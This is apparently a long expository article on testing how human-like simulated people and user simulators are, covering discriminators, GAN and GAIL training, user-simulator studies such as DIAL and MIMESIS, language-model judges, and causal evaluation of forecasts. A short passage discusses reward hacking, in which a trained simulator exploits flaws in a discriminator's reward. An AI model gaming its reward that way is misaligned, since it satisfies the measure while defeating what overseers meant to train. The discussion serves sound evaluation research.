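Suppose people always wave back when somebody waves at them, which happens half the time, and never wave otherwise. A model also waves half the time, but at random. A discriminator that receives only the responder's movements finds waving in half of the real scenes and half of the generated ones, so it can't exceed 50% accuracy, but one that receives both partners' movements can.

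| What happens | People | Model | $D(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner waves, responder waves | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Partner waves, responder doesn't | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Partner doesn't wave, responder does | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Neither waves | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

The discriminator should label a scene as generated if only one partner waves, and as real otherwise. It then labels every real scene and half of the generated ones correctly, for an accuracy of 75%.

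Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe a way to test whether two things are related. They pair each item with its real partner in one set and with a randomly chosen one in the other, then train a classifier to tell the sets apart. Researchers could use this test on recorded conversations to check whether a discriminator can detect that two people are responding to each other, before they rely on it to evaluate a model.

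### Why a score of 50% proves little

The formula describes the ideal discriminator, and a real one may do worse. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves that the total variation distance is at least 2*a* − 1, where *a* is a classifier's expected accuracy. An accuracy of 65% therefore implies a distance of at least 0.3. An accuracy of 50% implies only that the distance is at least 0, which is true of any two distributions.

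A test with too few scenes can miss a real difference. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% has a 26% chance of reaching statistical significance with 100 test scenes and a 94% chance with 1,000. Scenes used to train the classifier can't be used to test it, and flexible classifiers, which can find more complicated patterns, need more training scenes.

The classifier may also be too simple. Logistic regression, a common method, uses the same formula as the simple probes described earlier. If its features are whether the partner waved and whether the responder waved, it will learn to output 0.5 for every scene, because neither wave alone indicates whether the behaviour is human and the method cannot represent whether the two match.

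The data may also leave out behaviour that matters. For example, a discriminator that receives only customers' positions cannot detect that nobody in the generated café coughs at queue-jumpers.

A discriminator's accuracy is especially poor at revealing differences in rare behaviour. If 2% of real scenes include a queue-jumper and the model never generates one, even the ideal discriminator scores only 51%. A test based on accuracy would need about 15,000 scenes to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Yet if 1,000 real scenes contained 20 queue-jumpers and 1,000 generated scenes contained none, the difference would clearly not be due to chance. Accuracy misses this because it counts every correct answer equally, however strong the evidence behind it. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) proposes using the classifier's probabilities instead. These can be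 used to estimate $p(x)/q(x)$, which is how many times more common each scene is in real life than under the model. Such a test, or a separate count of rare events, is better suited to research on norms because violations and sanctions are both rare.

### Succeeding for the wrong reason

A discriminator can also succeed by using differences that have nothing to do with behaviour. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested models that generated pictures of bedrooms and faces. Their classifiers achieved near-perfect accuracy on every model, whether its pictures looked good or bad, because all the generated pictures contained a faint checkerboard pattern. When the researchers replaced the pixels of all the pictures with the output of a network trained on natural images, the classifiers' scores differed between good and bad models.

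Superficial traces can also reveal whether a conversation is human or generated. If people type straight apostrophes and a model produces curly ones, a discriminator could reach 100% accuracy from the apostrophes alone. Similarly, generated movement may be smoother than recorded movement because cameras add noise. Developers can remove such traces by processing real and generated data in the same way, but they have to know about a trace to remove it, and they may also remove something important. Typing errors, for example, are partly formatting and partly human behaviour.

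It helps to look at which scenes the discriminator was most confident about and which features it used. Lopez-Paz and Oquab did this with a classifier that separated positive from negative facial expressions. The classifier relied on the eyebrows, the lips and the lines around a smile, which suggests it was using the expressions themselves rather than, say, the lighting.

### Training a model against a discriminator

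Developers can use a discriminator to improve a model as well as to test it. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, a generator produces examples and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. They train on opposite sides of the same formula:

$$\min_{G}\max_{D}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average and $q$ is the distribution that the generator $G$ produces. The computer first adjusts the discriminator to raise this value, by giving real examples higher probabilities and generated ones lower probabilities. It then adjusts the generator to reduce it, and repeats the two steps many times. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

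They proved that the process ends with $q = p$ and the discriminator outputting 0.5 everywhere if both networks are flexible enough and the discriminator reaches its optimum after every change to the generator. Real networks don't meet these conditions, so in practice nothing guarantees a perfect match.

*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) applied the idea to actions. Its method, GAIL, addresses a weakness of behavioural cloning, which trains a system to copy what people did in each recorded situation. As in the traffic models, small errors build up, so a simulated customer may end up standing on the taped patch, where no recording shows what to do.

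In GAIL, the discriminator receives a situation together with the action taken in it. Reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error, then adjusts the system's policy $\pi$ to produce pairs that the discriminator takes for human ones. Standing on the patch is itself unlike anything in the recordings, so the system learns to avoid steps that lead there. The quantity it has to match is the occupancy measure, which records how often each pair occurs:

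$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = s\mid\pi)$$

where $s$ is a situation, $a$ is an action, $t$ counts the steps, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) extends the method to several agents at once.

GAIL grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, but its discriminator is a poor guide to what people want. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) warns that the rewards the discriminator learns might not correspond to a true reward. Once the imitation is perfect, the ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state-action pair, so reaching the cake earns the same reward as slipping on the wet floor.

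Li, Gauci and Groß's method, Turing Learning, came out of a similar idea that Li and others published in 2013, a year before GANs. They wanted to use only the movements of robots in a swarm to work out the rules the robots were following. They used two populations of computer programs, one of candidate rules and one of classifiers. A replica robot running one of the candidate rules moved among the real robots. A rule's score was the share of classifiers that mistook its replica for a real robot, and a classifier's score was the average of its accuracy on real robots and its accuracy on replicas. Both populations then evolved according to these scores.

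The researchers had written the robots' rules, so they could check the inferred rules against them. They report that Turing Learning inferred the rules accurately in simulation and also worked with physical robots. They also proved that a method based on a fixed measure of distance would choose the wrong rule for these behaviours, even if it found its best solution.

This is encouraging evidence that learning to pass for a real participant can uncover the rule behind the behaviour. But the robots were identical and reacted only to their current sensor readings, and the researchers usually gave the program the form of the rule. A replica customer could pass as human by walking round the tape without sharing people's reasons for avoiding it.

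### Early systems for social behaviour

Researchers soon applied these methods to interactions between people, and their discriminators differed in how much of the interaction they received. Ko, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Nonverbal Social Behavior Generation for Social Robots Using End-to-End Learning*, taught a simulated humanoid robot to respond to people by bowing, shaking hands, hugging or shielding its face. They added a discriminator to discourage impossible movements. It received only the robot's poses, so it couldn't detect when a realistic movement was the wrong response, such as a bow to someone who was crying. The robot learned which response to give from a separate penalty for departing from the recorded response.

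In *SocialInteractionGAN*, Airale, Vaufreydaz and Alameda-Pineda (2021) used a discriminator with two parts, one that evaluated each person's actions separately and one that evaluated the whole group. They trained their model on 600 short scenes of three people talking at a party. The model received three seconds of each person's actions, such as speaking, gesturing or drinking, and generated the next few seconds.

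| Training | Distance from real sequences (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Both parts of the discriminator | 0.24 |
| Individual part only | 0.42 |
| Group part only | 0.77 |
| No discriminator, only a penalty for departing from the recording | 0.29 |

Both parts evidently helped. The version with no discriminator also came close, but its characters varied their actions much less than real people did. Airale and colleagues measured the distances with a network trained to estimate how often each action occurs in a sequence, so the distances may not capture how well the three people coordinated, which would put the group part at a disadvantage.

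In *Social Motion Prediction with Cognitive Hierarchies* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2023), a GAIL discriminator evaluated the movements of five basketball players together. The players were practising passing and stealing the ball, so whether a movement made sense depended on what the other players were doing. The researchers combined GAIL with behavioural cloning.

### Why the final test needs a new discriminator

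Suppose developers train the model of reply delays against the discriminator in the earlier table and never update that discriminator. It gives short delays the highest probability of being human, so the model learns to reply quickly every time. The old discriminator now classifies every generated reply as human, and its accuracy falls from 65% to about 33%. But the model has become easier to detect. People reply quickly only half the time, so a new discriminator trained on the model's current output could reach 75%.

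Goodfellow and colleagues warn of a similar collapse, in which a generator's output loses variety if it trains for too long against an unchanged discriminator. Updating the discriminator helps during training, but Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that a discriminator trained alongside one generator may become too specialised in that generator's quirks to make a good test. They recommend training a new discriminator on data not used in the earlier training.

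Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, follow much of this advice. They built a user simulator, a model that plays the human side of a conversation, to test a mental health chatbot. After each of the simulated user's messages, a discriminator estimates the probability $p_t$ that the user is real. The message's reward is the change in the log-odds:

$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}$$

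If a message lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.3, its reward is −1.25. The system takes the two messages with the lowest rewards in a conversation, generates eight alternatives to each, and trains the simulator to prefer the best of them. The researchers then train another discriminator on the new simulator's conversations and start the next round.

They argue that working in rounds "naturally prevents reward hacking" (exploiting flaws in the reward). It does limit the problem, because the simulator can exploit each discriminator for only one round. However, all the discriminators had the same design, so retraining won't reveal any differences that this design tends to miss. A final test with a different kind of model would be more convincing.

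Copying is another weakness that retraining does not remove. A system that replayed its training recordings at random would produce human behaviour, and a discriminator could do little better than chance. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest comparing the generated scenes with the training recordings and, separately, with new ones. The two results should be similar if the system is not copying. A large enough sample of generated scenes would also reveal copying, because the same scenes would recur.

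### Who should be the judge?

A trained classifier has an advantage over human judges because it can be trained on thousands of examples from the system under test. In the second round of DIAL, the discriminator's accuracy rose from 54% after the user's first message to 76% after the tenth. Human judges who saw a real and a simulated conversation side by side picked the real one in 56% of 100 pairs, which is consistent with guessing.

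The side-by-side format should have made the judges' task easier. In the example of reply delays, an ideal judge who knows that exactly one of two replies is human picks the right one 69.5% of the time, compared with 65% when judging them one at a time. The judges also belonged to the research team and had used the simulators before. People may be bad at noticing faint statistical patterns over a long conversation. The classifier still isn't the better judge for every purpose. A difference that no person can detect may matter a good deal for predicting how real users will behave, but it may not matter if the aim is for users to find a simulated partner believable.

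Developers can also ask a language model which conversation is real. This is quick and needs no labelled examples. But without examples, the model has to rely on general ideas about how people write, so it could mistake a careful writer for a machine or miss a phrase that a simulator overuses. If the same model wrote the conversations, it may also share their oddities and so fail to notice them. Language models are probably more useful for narrower questions whose answers people can check. In DIAL, for instance, a language model identified faults in the chatbot's replies, and the researchers compared its findings with human judgement on 100 conversations.

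All these judges are passive: they assess interactions that have already happened. A judge who takes part can create the situation that distinguishes people from machines. Suppose real customers object to 80% of queue-jumpers and simulated customers never object. If someone jumps the queue in one scene in 50, the ideal passive discriminator can use this difference to reach only 50.8% accuracy. A judge who pushes into the queue and waits for a reaction can reach 90% in a single attempt.

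A program can also interact with the system it is judging. In the 2013 version of Turing Learning, the classifiers controlled what the agent was responding to while they observed it. Li, Gauci and Groß note that such classifiers could extract information that passive observation might miss. Interaction also exposes a system that replays recordings, because a recording can't respond to anything new. For the same reason, researchers can't reuse old recordings for the human side of an interactive test. To test behaviour in a queue, for example, they need someone to push in front of real people.

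## What have tests of human-likeness found?

Many recent tests of human-likeness involve user simulators, because companies want to try out chatbots on simulated customers before real ones use them. The easiest way to simulate a customer is to ask a general-purpose language model to play one. Researchers have used trained classifiers, human readers and other language models to compare these simulated customers with real people. They have also checked whether simulated people respond to psychology experiments as real people did, and whether chatbots fail as often with simulated users as with real ones.

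### Trained classifiers

Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, compared people and language models that had played customers in the same tasks, such as exchanging a pair of shoes. A program calculated 19 numbers from the customer's messages in each conversation, including average message length, how often the customer said things like "please", and how much of the necessary information came in the first message. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many simple decision rules, then learned to separate people from models. On new tasks it was right 92% to 99% of the time, depending on which model played the customer and whether the setting was a shop or an airline.

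The researchers then used the classifier to build better simulated customers. A language model wrote a program that generates personas, which are instructions on how to behave, such as holding back the order number at first. It revised the program up to 70 times. The researchers kept the version whose customers scored best on two measures: the classifier's estimate of the probability that they were human, and how well they covered the range of real customers' behaviour. In the shop tasks, with DeepSeek-V3.1 playing the customer, the average estimated probability of being human rose from 0.11 to 0.66, compared with 0.96 for real people.

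The classifier never trained on these new customers, so it could miss whatever was still odd about them. This seems to have happened when the researchers simulated people talking to a general-purpose assistant. The classifier gave the simulated users an average probability of 0.990 and real users 0.989. A separate measure compared how users dealt with unclear points, such as how often they asked questions, expressed doubt or contradicted the assistant. Real people in conversations the researchers had set aside scored 86% for similarity to the human average. The new simulated users scored 35%, no better than the old ones (37%).

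DIAL, the method for training simulated users of a mental health chatbot, is less prone to this problem because it uses a new classifier in each round. Zhu and colleagues trained each classifier on 1,600 conversations and tested it on another 400.

### Human readers

DIAL's four human judges each read 25 pairs of conversations, one real and one simulated, for every version of the simulator. They had two minutes to pick the real one and then learned whether they were right, so they could improve with practice. In the table, the classifier's score is the correlation between its predictions and the correct answers, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

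| Version of the simulator | Judges picked the real conversation | Classifier after 1 turn | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only to predict users' messages | 67% | 0.24 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| After one round of DIAL | 64% | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| After two rounds | 56% | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| After three rounds | 55% | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

By the third round, the judges' accuracy was consistent with guessing. The classifier could still detect the simulator after ten turns, with a correlation of 0.34, which corresponds to being right about two-thirds of the time. However, the judges had only two minutes to read two conversations, while the classifier had no time limit. The judges also saw few pairs, so a drop in their accuracy from 67% to 55% would occur by chance about one time in twelve. The classifier's results are therefore better evidence than the judges' that DIAL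 made the simulator more realistic.

Chopra and colleagues recruited outside judges and, after removing unreliable responses, had 16 judges and 87 conversations from the shop tasks. The judges read a conversation and said whether the customer was a person or a bot, or that they were not sure. They called the customers with the new personas human 80.4% of the time, real people 80.0% of the time, and the standard simulated customers 46.5% of the time. With so few conversations, the true rates for the new personas and real people could differ by several percentage points. The classifier, however, had given the customers with the new personas clearly lower scores than real people.

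In both studies, people missed differences that a classifier detected. However, the judges could only read finished transcripts, and a simulator might do worse if judges could question it. Movement seems harder to fake than text, since viewers usually preferred real movement to DyaPlex's.

### Language models as judges

In *CitySim*, Bougie and Watanabe (2025) simulated 1,000 inhabitants of Tokyo who plan their days, choose places to visit and talk to friends. They asked GPT-4o to compare the inhabitants' daily routines with those from earlier simulations and pick the more human-like, judging by naturalness, coherence and plausibility. GPT-4o chose CitySim's routines most often. The paper reports this result under the heading "Pairwise Human Preferences", although the judge was a language model.

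Bougie and Watanabe acknowledge that the method is circular. The simulated inhabitants ran on GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same family as the judge, and language models tend to favour text in their own style. To reduce this bias, they had a third model rewrite all the routines in the same format. The rival simulations generally ran on GPT-4o-mini as well, so a shared style would not easily explain why CitySim beat them.

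A more serious weakness is that GPT-4o compared simulations only with each other. CitySim could win every comparison and still be far from real life. The criteria may also favour tidiness. A real day in which someone goes back for a forgotten umbrella and gives up on the gym might seem less coherent than a simulated one.

Comparisons with records of what people did are better evidence. Bougie and Watanabe report that their simulated inhabitants divided their time much as people did in a 2021 Japanese national survey, and travelled at similar hours. But the inhabitants visited famous places and brands too often, and too few of them appeared in small streets. The inhabitants also answered a well-being questionnaire in place of 1,200 real respondents. On a scale where 1 is perfect, their answers scored 0.36, compared with 0.28 for the best earlier simulation and 0.45 for a conventional statistical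 model trained on people's activities and locations.

Language models can be unreliable even on narrower questions. In the DIAL study, GPT-5 searched 100 conversations for faults in the chatbot's replies. A human checker agreed with only 45% of the faults GPT-5 reported, and GPT-5 missed 14% of the faults the checker found. The checker agreed with 64% of the faults Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported, but that model missed 43% of those the checker found. Only one person did the checking, and many of the disputed faults were matters of degree, such as whether a reply lacked empathy.

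### Do simulated people reproduce findings about real ones?

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, in which a judge converses with a respondent and decides whether it is human. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, make three complaints about it:

- The verdict is subjective and depends on how fluent the judge expects a respondent to be.
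- A yes-or-no answer does not reveal what is missing.
- Every new system needs new human judges, which is expensive.

Some evidence supports the first complaint. One of DIAL's judges failed to identify the first-round simulator in 24% of pairs and another failed in 56%, but each judged 25 pairs, so much of the difference could be luck. Chopra and colleagues found stronger evidence. Their judges did not recognise real people as human in a fifth of cases, which suggests that some real customers did not write the way the judges expected people to. A classifier does not rely on judges' expectations, but its designers decide what it measures.

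The second complaint applies to tests that give only a verdict, and much less to classifiers. A random forest can show which features it relied on, and DIAL's discriminator scores every message. DIAL's judges needed at most 200 minutes per simulator. That is not much effort compared with the alternative that Liu and colleagues propose, which needed experts to set up, though testing another model with it afterwards takes little work.

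Their alternative is HumanStudy-Bench, which puts simulated participants through 12 published experiments and checks whether they reproduce 45 findings. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), an earlier report by the same team, the models answer as individual participants, and a program then repeats the original statistical analysis. A model therefore can't score well just by stating what a famous study concluded. The newer paper tests each of ten models with four kinds of instruction, using 6,588 simulated participants each time.

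One score measures whether the human and simulated data lead to the same conclusion. In its simplest form it is

$$\text{agreement} = p_h\,p_s + (1-p_h)(1-p_s)$$

where $p_h$ is the probability that an effect exists, given the human data, and $p_s$ is the same probability given the simulated data. If the human data make an effect 99% likely and the simulated data make it 20% likely, the score is about 0.21. If the simulated data leave the question at 50%, the score is 0.5. A longer version of the formula also gives a low score to a strong effect in the wrong direction.

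The best of the 40 combinations of model and instructions averaged 0.589, and the worst averaged 0.359. Where people had shown an effect in a particular direction, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. Among the results in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the size of the published effects. A second score, which measured how well the effect sizes matched, never exceeded 0.292 out of 1.

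One experiment asks people to choose between a safe option and a risky one. People tend to choose the safe one when the wording stresses gains and the risky one when it stresses losses, but the models often chose the safe one with either wording. In another experiment, on how people misjudge a norm, students thought their peers were more comfortable with campus drinking habits than they were themselves, by 1.71 points on the rating scale, while the typical gap among simulated students was 0.63. If simulated people misjudge each other less than real ones do, a simulation could make an unpopular norm look easier to change than it is.

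Liu and colleagues also varied the instructions. Telling a model to act as a human participant slightly lowered its average agreement with people. Adding details such as age and occupation raised agreement by 0.034, and adding a life story made almost no difference on average. In Chopra and colleagues' study, better instructions on how to communicate nearly doubled the share of simulated customers that readers took for human. The two studies do not conflict, because Chopra and colleagues' instructions did not concern who the customer was. Together, they suggest that a model can write like a person without making the choices a person would.

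The mismatch in the size of effects may be partly due to using the originally published effects as the standard. For the experiment on safe and risky options, Liu and colleagues list an original effect of 1.05 and later estimates from other human studies of 0.31, 0.52 and 0.97. For the experiment on drinking, they list an original effect of 1.31 and later estimates of 0.44, 0.70 and 1.04. The studies did not all measure effects in the same way, but on these figures some groups of real people also showed less than half the published effect. Most of the models were small or cheap, such as GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the strongest models of 2026 might do better. The score measures a simulated population's average response in a text version of an experiment, so a high score would not show that two simulated people could hold a natural conversation.

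### Do chatbots fail as often with simulated users?

A developer who tests a chatbot on simulated users needs it to succeed about as often as it would with real ones. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested the same GPT-5.5-based agent with real and simulated users. It completed 63.6% of its tasks with real users, but 82% to 84% when one of three frontier models played the user. With two small models that had no training in the role, it completed 48% or 49%. With simulators trained for the role, its success rate was closer, within 10.3 percentage points of its rate with real users.

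MIMESIS is one of these trained simulators. Its makers, most of them at Meta, first trained it to predict the user's next message in real conversations. They thought this was not enough, because records of conversations leave out people's reasons. They then used data in which people had reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply, and trained the model to write such private thoughts before it answers. Finally, they rewarded it for showing 13 awkward habits of real users at suitable moments, such as changing the requirements partway through or not answering a request for clarification.

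The larger version of MIMESIS scored 94.0 on a test of how closely whole conversations resemble human ones, while the best frontier model, Claude Opus 5, scored 80.6. MIMESIS led by only 65.7 to 64.9 on a broader test of simulation, even though it had been trained on that test's environments, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 both did better on its social simulation part.

Simulated users that seem more human are not always more useful for testing chatbots. Zhu and colleagues ran 14 chatbots with simulated and real users and compared how often each chatbot made mistakes. They also scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the simulators' messages as a whole matched those of real users.

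| Simulator | Match with real users' messages | Correlation with chatbots' real fault rates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 trained to predict users' messages | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| The same, after two rounds of DIAL | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| The same, after three rounds | 0.97 | 0.78 |

Training Llama to predict users' messages made it write far more like users but did not make it better at identifying the faulty chatbots. DIAL seems to have helped identify them, although these correlations are all imprecise because there were only 14 chatbots.

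In a further check, Zhu and colleagues simulated a trial that the company had already run with real users. Engineers had retrained three chatbots on data from the simulator to reduce faults. In the simulation, faults increased in all three. The paper describes the real results as consistent with this, but with real users the third chatbot's fault rate fell slightly, from 1.54% to 1.42%, and the only clear change was an increase for the first chatbot. This check used the simulator from before DIAL, so it is not evidence for DIAL.

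Developers also train agents on simulated users. Phan and colleagues found that agents trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.5 across eight environments, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The MIMESIS-trained agents also did better with all nine unfamiliar users tested, but these users were language models too. Chopra and colleagues tested their agents on people. An agent trained partly on their personas completed 36.4% of its tasks, compared with 29.5% for one trained only on standard simulated customers. The test included only 239 conversations, so this difference could be due to chance.

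### What gives simulated people away

In Chopra and colleagues' tests, the most obvious difference between people and standard simulated customers is that people write much less.

| Feature | People | Standard simulated customers | With the new personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 9.2 | 54.6 | 11.4 |
| Words in the first message | 20 | 72 | 13 |
| Rate of formal language | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
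| Rate of polite language | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Rate of uncertain language | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Rate of emotional language | 0.008 | 0.100 | 0.012 |

For the shop tasks, three measures of length made up about two-thirds of the classifier's weight: how many messages were very short, how long messages were on average, and how much their length varied. Politeness and acknowledgements such as "got it" made up another 17%. A classifier can therefore spot simulated customers almost perfectly while learning very little about what customers want or which conduct they consider acceptable.

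Repetition can also reveal that a user is simulated. In the DIAL study, 87% of the two-word sequences in a typical real user's messages were distinct, compared with 73% for the simulator trained only on prediction and 84% after three rounds of DIAL. Some features do not distinguish simulated users from real ones. For example, people in conversation tend to match each other's use of small words such as "the" and "not". Without any special training, Llama 3.3 matched the chatbot's use of these words to almost the same degree as real users did.

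The second large difference is that standard simulated customers are more cooperative than real ones. They volunteer information, and in the DIAL study GPT-4o almost never became angry with the chatbot. Untrained models also agreed with the chatbot more often than real users did. This probably helps explain why the agent in the MIMESIS study succeeded so much more often with frontier models than with people. The difference does not seem to come from researchers' assumptions about difficult customers. When Chopra and colleagues began their search with only polite, patient and trusting personas, it still produced customers about as human-like as when they began with a mixture.

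The simulated customers that readers took for human still differed from humans in some respects. Chopra and colleagues also compared average simulated and human behaviour in four areas. The table gives the results for the shop tasks with DeepSeek-V3.1, the model that played the customers in the readers' test. A score of 100% would mean an exact match with the human average.

| Area | Standard simulated customers | With the new personas | Another group of people |
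|---|---|---|---|
| Style, such as length and politeness | 29% | 47% | 84% |
| Giving information | 80% | 82% | 98% |
| Dealing with unclear points | 52% | 84% | 87% |
| Reacting to mistakes | 43% | 60% | 82% |

Style remained furthest from the human average, but readers could not tell these customers from people. The readers may have stopped looking for differences once the long, formal messages were gone.

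Timing is harder to assess from written conversations. MIMESIS improved most over Claude Opus 5 in how users exchange information (91 compared with 70) and in pacing (91 compared with 73), while several models were already close to perfect at keeping to a persona. Pacing here means how a conversation develops from one message to the next, and a transcript may not record how long each reply took. Mazumdar and colleagues measured such delays and found that animated faces lagged well behind people.

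These tests provide little evidence about norms. The most relevant measure is how customers react to mistakes, which counts accusations, emotional language and abrupt changes of approach. Simulated customers still do not closely match people on this measure. An angry reply to a chatbot that has lost an order is a kind of sanction, but the customer is responding to a mistake that affected them personally. None of the tests checks whether a simulated bystander would object to someone jumping ahead of other people in a queue.

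## Does predicting or imitating people well make a system act well among them?

A café robot that can forecast what customers will do still has to decide what to do itself. Its forecasts may not help, because it learned them from cases where people chose the actions, and customers may respond differently to the actions it chooses. A robot that imitated people perfectly would also share their faults.

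### Moves that people chose and moves that a system chooses

Suppose a café owner wants an assistant to negotiate with suppliers, and a developer trains it on transcripts of 1,000 negotiations. In half of them, the two sides were near agreement, and the supplier accepted the next offer with probability 0.8, whatever the negotiator did. In the other half, they were far apart, and the probability was 0.2. The negotiators could usually tell which was the case, perhaps from phone calls that the transcripts leave out. They made a concession in 90% of the negotiations that were near agreement and in 10% of the others.

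| Negotiator's move | Near agreement | Far from agreement | Supplier accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | 450 cases, 360 accepted | 50 cases, 10 accepted | 74% |
| Anything else | 50 cases, 40 accepted | 450 cases, 90 accepted | 26% |

A predictor trained on these transcripts would give acceptance a probability of 0.74 after a concession and 0.26 after any other move. Both figures are correct for the recordings. But if the assistant conceded every time, half of its negotiations would be near agreement and half would not, so suppliers would accept 50% of the time. They would accept just as often if it never conceded, so its concessions would lose money without making acceptance more likely.

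A concession that the assistant makes is an assigned action, meaning one that a system or an experimenter chooses. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, write the two quantities as

$$P(Y \mid h, a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(Y \mid h, \mathrm{do}(a))$$

where $h$ is the conversation so far, $a$ is the next move and $Y$ is the other person's response. The first is the probability of the response when a negotiator happened to make the move. The second is its probability when somebody sets the move from outside.

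A million more transcripts would not correct the error, because they would show the same 74%. The error comes from a confounder, a factor that influences both the move and the response. Here, the confounder is how close the two sides are. If the transcripts showed how close they were, the predictor would forecast 0.8 or 0.2 regardless of the move, and the two quantities would be equal. The transcripts must also include the move in question. If no negotiator ever walked out, they contain no evidence of how suppliers respond to a walkout.

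Confounders can also mislead a system that learns norms from sanctions. If customers push into a queue mainly in front of friends, recordings will show few objections. A robot that concluded from these recordings that people tolerate pushing in would meet objections when it pushed in front of strangers.

### How often do researchers test forecasts this way?

Jiang and Wang, of New York University, audited 113 works published between 1999 and 2026, most of them about social world models, which predict how other agents will act or what they will think. They looked for experiments in which the system or an experimenter selected an action, a real person responded, and the researchers compared that response with a forecast based on the action and on what was known when it was chosen. The table sorts 106 of the works by their main evaluation. The other seven had none that Jiang and Wang could classify.

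| What the main evaluation tested | Works |
|---|---|
| Whether the system could tell what another agent currently thinks or feels | 25 |
| Whether the system achieved its objective | 40 |
| Whether it could predict what followed actions in recorded data | 32 |
| How a person responded to an assigned action | 9 |

Only two of the nine studies in the last row scored a forecast that met the conditions. In one, by Soh and colleagues (2020), participants watched a robot succeed or fail at randomly assigned tasks, and a model forecast how much they would trust the robot with other tasks. The other, by Mandel and colleagues, concerned an educational game. Carroll and colleagues (2019) nearly met them by forecasting a human partner's moves in a game. But their forecasts used only the state of the game, so the scores could not show whether the model could predict how people would respond to a particular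 move by the system.

Jiang and Wang checked every experiment in the 25 works that used language models, including those in appendices, and found none that met all three conditions. DialToM, for example, scored forecasts about conversations that had already taken place. Zhou and colleagues tested their method for choosing replies on a partner played by GPT-4o, not a person.

The audit describes a sample and cannot show how common such tests are in the field. Both qualifying studies turned up only in a final search for such studies, so there may well be others. Language models proposed the first classifications, and an author who knew the hypothesis reviewed them all. A second author regraded the nine decisive cases without seeing the first grades, agreed on seven and picked out the same two studies. Jiang and Wang also broadened their written inclusion rule after collecting the works, though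 the two studies still qualify under the narrower versions they tried. The result concerns what researchers have measured, and current models may forecast responses to their own actions well, but these studies do not provide evidence that they do.

### An experiment that would test it

Jiang and Wang propose an experiment, which they have not run, in which a system negotiates with a person. At one turn, selected by a rule fixed in advance, the system sends one of two prepared messages. One concedes an item, and the other repeats the offer with a justification. A random draw with equal odds decides which. Before the draw, three predictors record the probability that the person will accept:

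- one uses only the conversation so far
- one uses only the move, and so gives its average acceptance rate
- one uses both.

The researchers then calculate the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting acceptance as 1 and anything else as 0, so lower scores are better. In the supplier example, a predictor that learned 0.74 and 0.26 from the transcripts would average 0.19 on new recordings, compared with 0.25 for always forecasting 0.5. With randomly chosen moves, it would average 0.31, which is worse than always forecasting 0.5. The experiment would therefore reveal an error that improves the predictor's score on recordings.

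The predictor that uses both the conversation and the move has to beat both predictors that use only one. If it beats the one that uses only the conversation, knowing the move helps, and if it beats the one that uses only the move, it has learned more than which message works better on average. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the move sometimes makes no difference. In the supplier example, even a perfect predictor could not beat one that used only the conversation. The researchers would need to choose messages that people respond to differently.

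Some replies may also go missing. Jiang and Wang would count a person who leaves as not accepting, but would treat a lost message as unknown and recalculate the result under the most and least favourable assumptions. The experiment covers only one response, so it would not show which message leads to the better final deal.

### Better forecasts can lead to worse decisions

Even accurately predicting how people will respond to assigned actions doesn't guarantee that a system will choose well. Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, studied Refraction, a game in which children learn fractions by splitting laser beams to power spaceships. Many players gave up early, so the researchers wanted a system to choose each player's next concept. Its reward was the number of concepts a player completed after the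 first.

They had records of 11,300 players. The game had picked each concept for these players at random from those allowed, which removes the kind of confounding in the supplier example. From the records they built models that treat a player as being in one of 5, 10, 15 or 20 hidden states. Models with more states gave higher probabilities to the behaviour of players they had not trained on. But the estimated reward from acting on the models was highest with 10 states.

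Mandel and colleagues explain that a prediction score counts every detail, including those that don't matter to the decision. A robot making tea could score well by modelling the exact temperature of lukewarm water, when it only needs to know whether the water is boiling. Similarly, a café robot could get much better at predicting how customers swing their arms without learning when to get out of their way.

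The researchers estimated the fall in reward from players whose random sequence happened to match what the system would have chosen, and such estimates were imprecise. They never tried the 15-state and 20-state versions on players. Their planning method was also approximate, so some of the fall may be due to the planning rather than to what the models had learned.

The researchers did test the 10-state version, with 2,000 new players in four equal groups. Players who met the concepts in the order it produced earned 32% more reward on average than those who met them in random order or in the game designers' order. The designers' intuition did not help, since their order did no better than a random one. So a predictive model was useful when the researchers selected it for the decisions it led to.

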